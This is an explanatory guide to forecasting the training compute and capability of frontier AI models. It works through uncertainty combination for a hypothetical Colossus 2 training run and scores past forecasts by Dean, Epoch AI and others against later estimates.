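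The paper puts m between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model that uses 100 times as much compute per answer performs like one with 10 times as much training compute. If m is 1, it performs like one with 100 times as much. Toby Ord's estimate that matching 100 times as much pretraining takes 1,000 times as much compute per answer corresponds to an m of 1.5.

Whether longer answers or a larger training run would take less compute depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a model trained with 5e26 FLOP has 100 billion active parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Each answer takes 2e14 FLOP, and one 100 times as long takes 2e16. Training a model with ten times the compute would take an extra 4.5e27 FLOP, enough for about 225 billion of the long answers. For a few thousand hard research problems, longer answers take far less compute. For a service that answers hundreds of billions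 of hard questions, the larger training run could take less compute overall.

The exchange also has limits. Most techniques can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of compute on their own, and even combinations rarely replace more than a few. If a task is too hard for the model, more attempts will not help, and only a better-trained model can solve it. Generating many answers works best when a program can check them, as with mathematical proofs or software tests. Without a reliable check, the model may generate a correct answer but fail to select it.

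*GATE*'s values come from research published in 2023, before reasoning models. Developers now train models to make use of longer answers, which may have changed both the exchange rate and its limits. Longer answers also complicate comparisons on the ECI and other benchmarks. If a new model scores higher but used ten times as much compute per answer, part of the gain came from the extra compute used to answer. An analyst who credits the whole gain to training compute will overestimate what the next large training run can achieve on its own.

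## How to combine the uncertainties in one forecast and score it

This example forecasts how much compute one training run at Colossus 2 could use. The site had about 1.5 million H100e in November 2026. At 1,979 trillion operations per second for each H100e, its peak speed is about 3e21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The other inputs are uncertain, so each gets a range that should have about a 90% chance of containing the true value.

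| Input | Low | High | Middle | Error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site used for the run | 50% | 100% | 70.7% | 1.41× |
| Number-format factor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.707 | 1.41× |
| Average utilization, stoppages included | 25% | 45% | 33.5% | 1.34× |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 180 days | 104 days | 1.73× |

The number-format factor is 1 for a run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.5 for one entirely in 16-bit. The middle values are geometric means, which suit inputs that are multiplied together. They give:

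2.97e21 × 0.707 × 0.707 × 0.335 × 8.98 million seconds ≈ 4.5e27 FLOP

### Combining the errors

Multiplying the four low values gives 9.6e26 FLOP, and multiplying the four high values gives 2.1e28, about 22 times as much. That range is too wide if the inputs are independent, because all four are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The natural logarithms of the errors in the table are 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.55, so:

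combined error = √(0.35² + 0.35² + 0.29² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.79

Since e^0.79 is 2.2, the estimate could be off by a factor of 2.2 either way, which gives a range of about 2e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The calculation assumes each input follows a bell curve on a log scale. If the ranges are instead treated as hard limits, with every value between them equally likely on a log scale, the factor falls only to about 2.1.

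The length of the run contributes the largest share of the uncertainty. Its squared uncertainty is 48% of the sum of squares, compared with 19% each for the share of the site and the number format, and 14% for utilization. Learning the exact length would reduce the forecast's error from 2.2x to 1.8x, while learning the exact utilization would reduce it only to 2.1x.

But the result is only as accurate as the ranges. Beam averaged 18% of its chips' 16-bit peak and DeepSeek-V3 reached 17% of its 8-bit peak, so a low value of 25% for utilization may be too high. Lowering it to 15% moves the central estimate to 3.5e27 FLOP and the range to 1.4e27–8.7e27. Utilization then contributes as much uncertainty as length.

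Uncertainty about the size of the site adds little to the combined error. Epoch AI says 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Adding an error of that size to those of the original four inputs would raise the combined error from 2.2x to only 2.5x.

### When the inputs depend on each other

Some of these inputs are probably correlated. In its 2025 projection of model counts, Epoch AI notes that its starting speed for an H100 could represent 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization or 8-bit at 25%, which give the same number of operations per second. A forecaster who chooses the format and the utilization independently may therefore count part of the same uncertainty twice.

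Errors can also reinforce each other. A developer may give its top-priority run both more of the site and more time. The table shows the extreme cases, in which the named inputs are perfectly correlated.

| Assumption | Error either way | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs independent | 2.2× | 2.0e27–9.9e27 |
| Utilization falls when the format factor rises | 1.9× | 2.3e27–8.6e27 |
| Share of the site and length rise together | 2.7× | 1.6e27–1.2e28 |
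| All four rise together | 4.6× | 9.6e26–2.1e28 |

Real correlations would be weaker, so the first three rows are more realistic than the last.

### Agreement with the trend

Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 gives about 5e27 FLOP for December 2026, close to the 4.5e27 estimated from the site. The agreement is weak evidence for the trend, because the site estimate's range is consistent with any growth rate between 2.7x and 8.2x a year.

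The dates do not quite match either. A 104-day run that started in mid-November 2026 would finish around the end of February 2027, and the model would come out later. The trend value for a July 2027 release would be 1.25e28 FLOP, which is above the top of the range.

More importantly, the calculation estimates only what the site could deliver if one run got at least half of it for at least two months. It does not show that such a run took place, and no public source reports one. SpaceX had also agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic. A forecast of the largest run would also need a probability that some developer gives one run that much of the site for that long.

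### From compute to capability

The range can be converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using the Llama comparison, which gave about 9 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. For algorithmic progress, 3x a year is a reasonable low assumption and 10x a high one. The table gives the expected gain over Grok 4 by December 2026, 17 months after its release.

| Algorithmic progress | Run of 2e27 FLOP | Run of 4.5e27 FLOP | Run of 9.9e27 FLOP |
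|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 12 points | 15 points | 18 points |
| 10× a year | 18 points | 21 points | 24 points |

Going from the smallest run to the largest adds about 6 points, and going from 3x to 10x algorithmic progress a year adds almost 7. But 3x to 10x is a narrow range. Across Epoch AI's full range of 2x to 50x, algorithmic progress would change the result by about 18 points, three times as much as the uncertainty about the size of the run.

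The number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute is also uncertain, and estimates from the Llama generations range from 7 to 11. Pairing 7 points with 3x algorithmic progress gives a gain of 11 points for the central run, and pairing 11 points with 10x gives 26. But these pairings exaggerate the uncertainty, because a smaller estimated effect of compute implies faster algorithmic progress. Pairing 7 points with 10x progress gives a gain of 17, and pairing 11 points with 3x gives 18.

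A test on GPT-6 Astra suggests that even the high assumption can be too low. Grok 4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which has 150 points. With the rough estimate of 8.6e26 FLOP for Astra, the same calculation predicts 157 to 163 points for September 2026, but Astra scored 166. The forecast may have been too low because OpenAI's methods were already better than xAI's in 2025, which would make Grok 4 a poor starting point for forecasting an OpenAI model. The compute estimate for Astra may also be wrong.

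### Forecasts of chips and forecasts of runs

The most detailed compute forecast that can be partly scored is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean multiplied expected annual growth of 1.35x in chip efficiency by 1.65x in chip production, and expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production.

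| Date | Dean's stock (H100e) | Estimate from chip sales (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 19–20 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | A little over 50 million (projected) |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | Too early to score |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was within about 10% of the estimate, partly because two errors canceled. Dean started from a higher stock and expected it to roughly double in 2025, while the sales-based estimate grew about 2.8-fold. Some of the difference in starting stock may come from older chips and smaller designers that the sales data leave out.

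The forecast for 2027 now looks low or about right, since the stock would reach about 100 million H100e even if spending on chips stopped growing after 2026.

Dean's forecast of the leading company's share was also close. For July 2025 to February 2026, he forecast that the company would have 9% of the world's compute, or 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

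The forecast of training runs did much worse. Dean assumed that the company would put 40% of its compute into training one model for eight months:

18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100e

At 30% of the 16-bit peak, these chips would perform about 4e27 operations in eight months. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4 and almost five times the rough estimate for Astra, which came out seven months after the forecast run was due to end. The forecast run would use 2.5 times the 260,000 H100e that OpenAI could probably have given to one run, and would last about 2.4 times the 100 days assumed for Astra. The estimate of the company's largest run was therefore poor, even though the estimates of the world's chips and the company's share of them were good.

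This may not be a clear miss, because Dean's total includes post-training and a developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but it described its uncertainty as "extremely wide". It is too early to score Dean's next run, of 2e28 FLOP by March 2027. That run would need about 1.9 million H100e for a year, more than the largest known site had in November 2026.

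The review's result also depends on how it combines its scores. It scores each prediction by the actual pace of progress relative to the scenario's, so 0.5 means half the predicted pace. Averaging by category gives 58–66% of the predicted pace, while a simple average of all the predictions gives 75%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and AI Futures Project did not want them to dominate the result because most of its uncertainty about future AI is about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

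An older case supports that choice. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who used compute to estimate when AI would reach human-level abilities. Alexander found that their forecasts of spending and chip performance per dollar were close to correct. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and he puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task, on which progress was slower than at the frontier. She had said she was less certain about this input than any other.

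### Counting models above 1e26 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would be above 1e26 FLOP. Its central scenario has 10 by the start of 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, a conservative scenario gives about 10 and an aggressive one about 80.

To get these counts, Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, with an adjustment for the number near the top. Finally, it projected how many notable models would come out each year and drew that many from the distribution.

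Only three models released before 2026 have training compute estimates above 1e26 FLOP in the sources used here: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra very probably also exceeds 1e26 FLOP, which would bring the count to four. That count is far below the projection, but it is a minimum because most leading models of 2026 have no compute estimate. No complete count exists for late 2026, so the projection for the start of 2027 cannot yet be scored.

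It may stay that way. Epoch AI based the projection on past models with known compute, so if developers disclose less, the measured count will fall below the projection even if they complete as many large runs as expected.

The number of models also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions later trained from it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single model. Outsiders widely guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model; if so, they would also count as one. Guidelines for the EU AI Act that Epoch AI cites treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The two rules could give quite different counts for the same releases.

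Epoch AI tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four compute thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. An error of five matters much more for a projection of 10 models than for one of 200.

### Predictions about GPT-5 and GPT-6

According to one argument from 2024, growth in the number of GPUs used to train leading models would slow significantly right after GPT-5. The assumption was that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 GPUs and 250 megawatts. Another tenfold increase would then need a site of several gigawatts, which would take years to build.

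Growth in the number of GPUs seems to have slowed, but probably not because of electricity. Grok 3 used about 82,000 H100s, judging by its estimated power draw, and OpenAI reported only that Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs a year and a half later. The computing equipment for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs needs about 210 megawatts, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. GPT-5 was also probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5, which would mean the large jump that was supposed to come before the slowdown never happened.

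Critics of the argument also pointed out that developers could train across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts would support a run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilization, but no developer has done such a run.

The forecaster gave the slowdown a probability of only 33%. Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the slowdown happened, the 33% forecast scores 0.45, worse than a 50% forecast, even though the argument correctly favored a slowdown. If it did not happen, the score is 0.11.

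A final score would need a definition of "significantly" and more time. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive says there are already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. If these are Blackwell GPUs and all of them trained one model for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput, the run would use 3.5e27 FLOP, and the slowdown would look more like a pause.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction was probably right, but it was fairly easy to make because OpenAI was adding chips quickly and only had to exceed a run from early 2025.

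Epoch AI also thought training compute would probably return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long. The rough estimate for Astra is well below that trend, but we cannot score this part of the forecast properly without a disclosed total.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Find out what the forecast counts. One training run, all training of a model and a developer's whole R&D compute can differ several-fold. Check whether the date refers to the end of training or the release.
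2. Check that the chip speed and the utilization refer to the same number format, and that the speed excludes sparsity.
3. Replace the starting point with another plausible one. If the forecast starts from Grok 4 or Astra, the starting figure is itself an estimate.
4. Look for inputs that depend on each other, and for ranges made by multiplying all the low values or all the high ones.
5. Change one input at a time to find the one or two that matter most, then look at the evidence for those first.
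6. Work out how many chips and how much power and money the forecast needs. Epoch AI cut the largest cluster in its central scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion after finding that all the projected runs together would need too much power.
7. If the forecast extends to capability, check the assumed rate of algorithmic progress and whether the effect of compute comes from the same method.
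8. Ask which published number could prove the forecast wrong, and whether anyone is likely to publish it.
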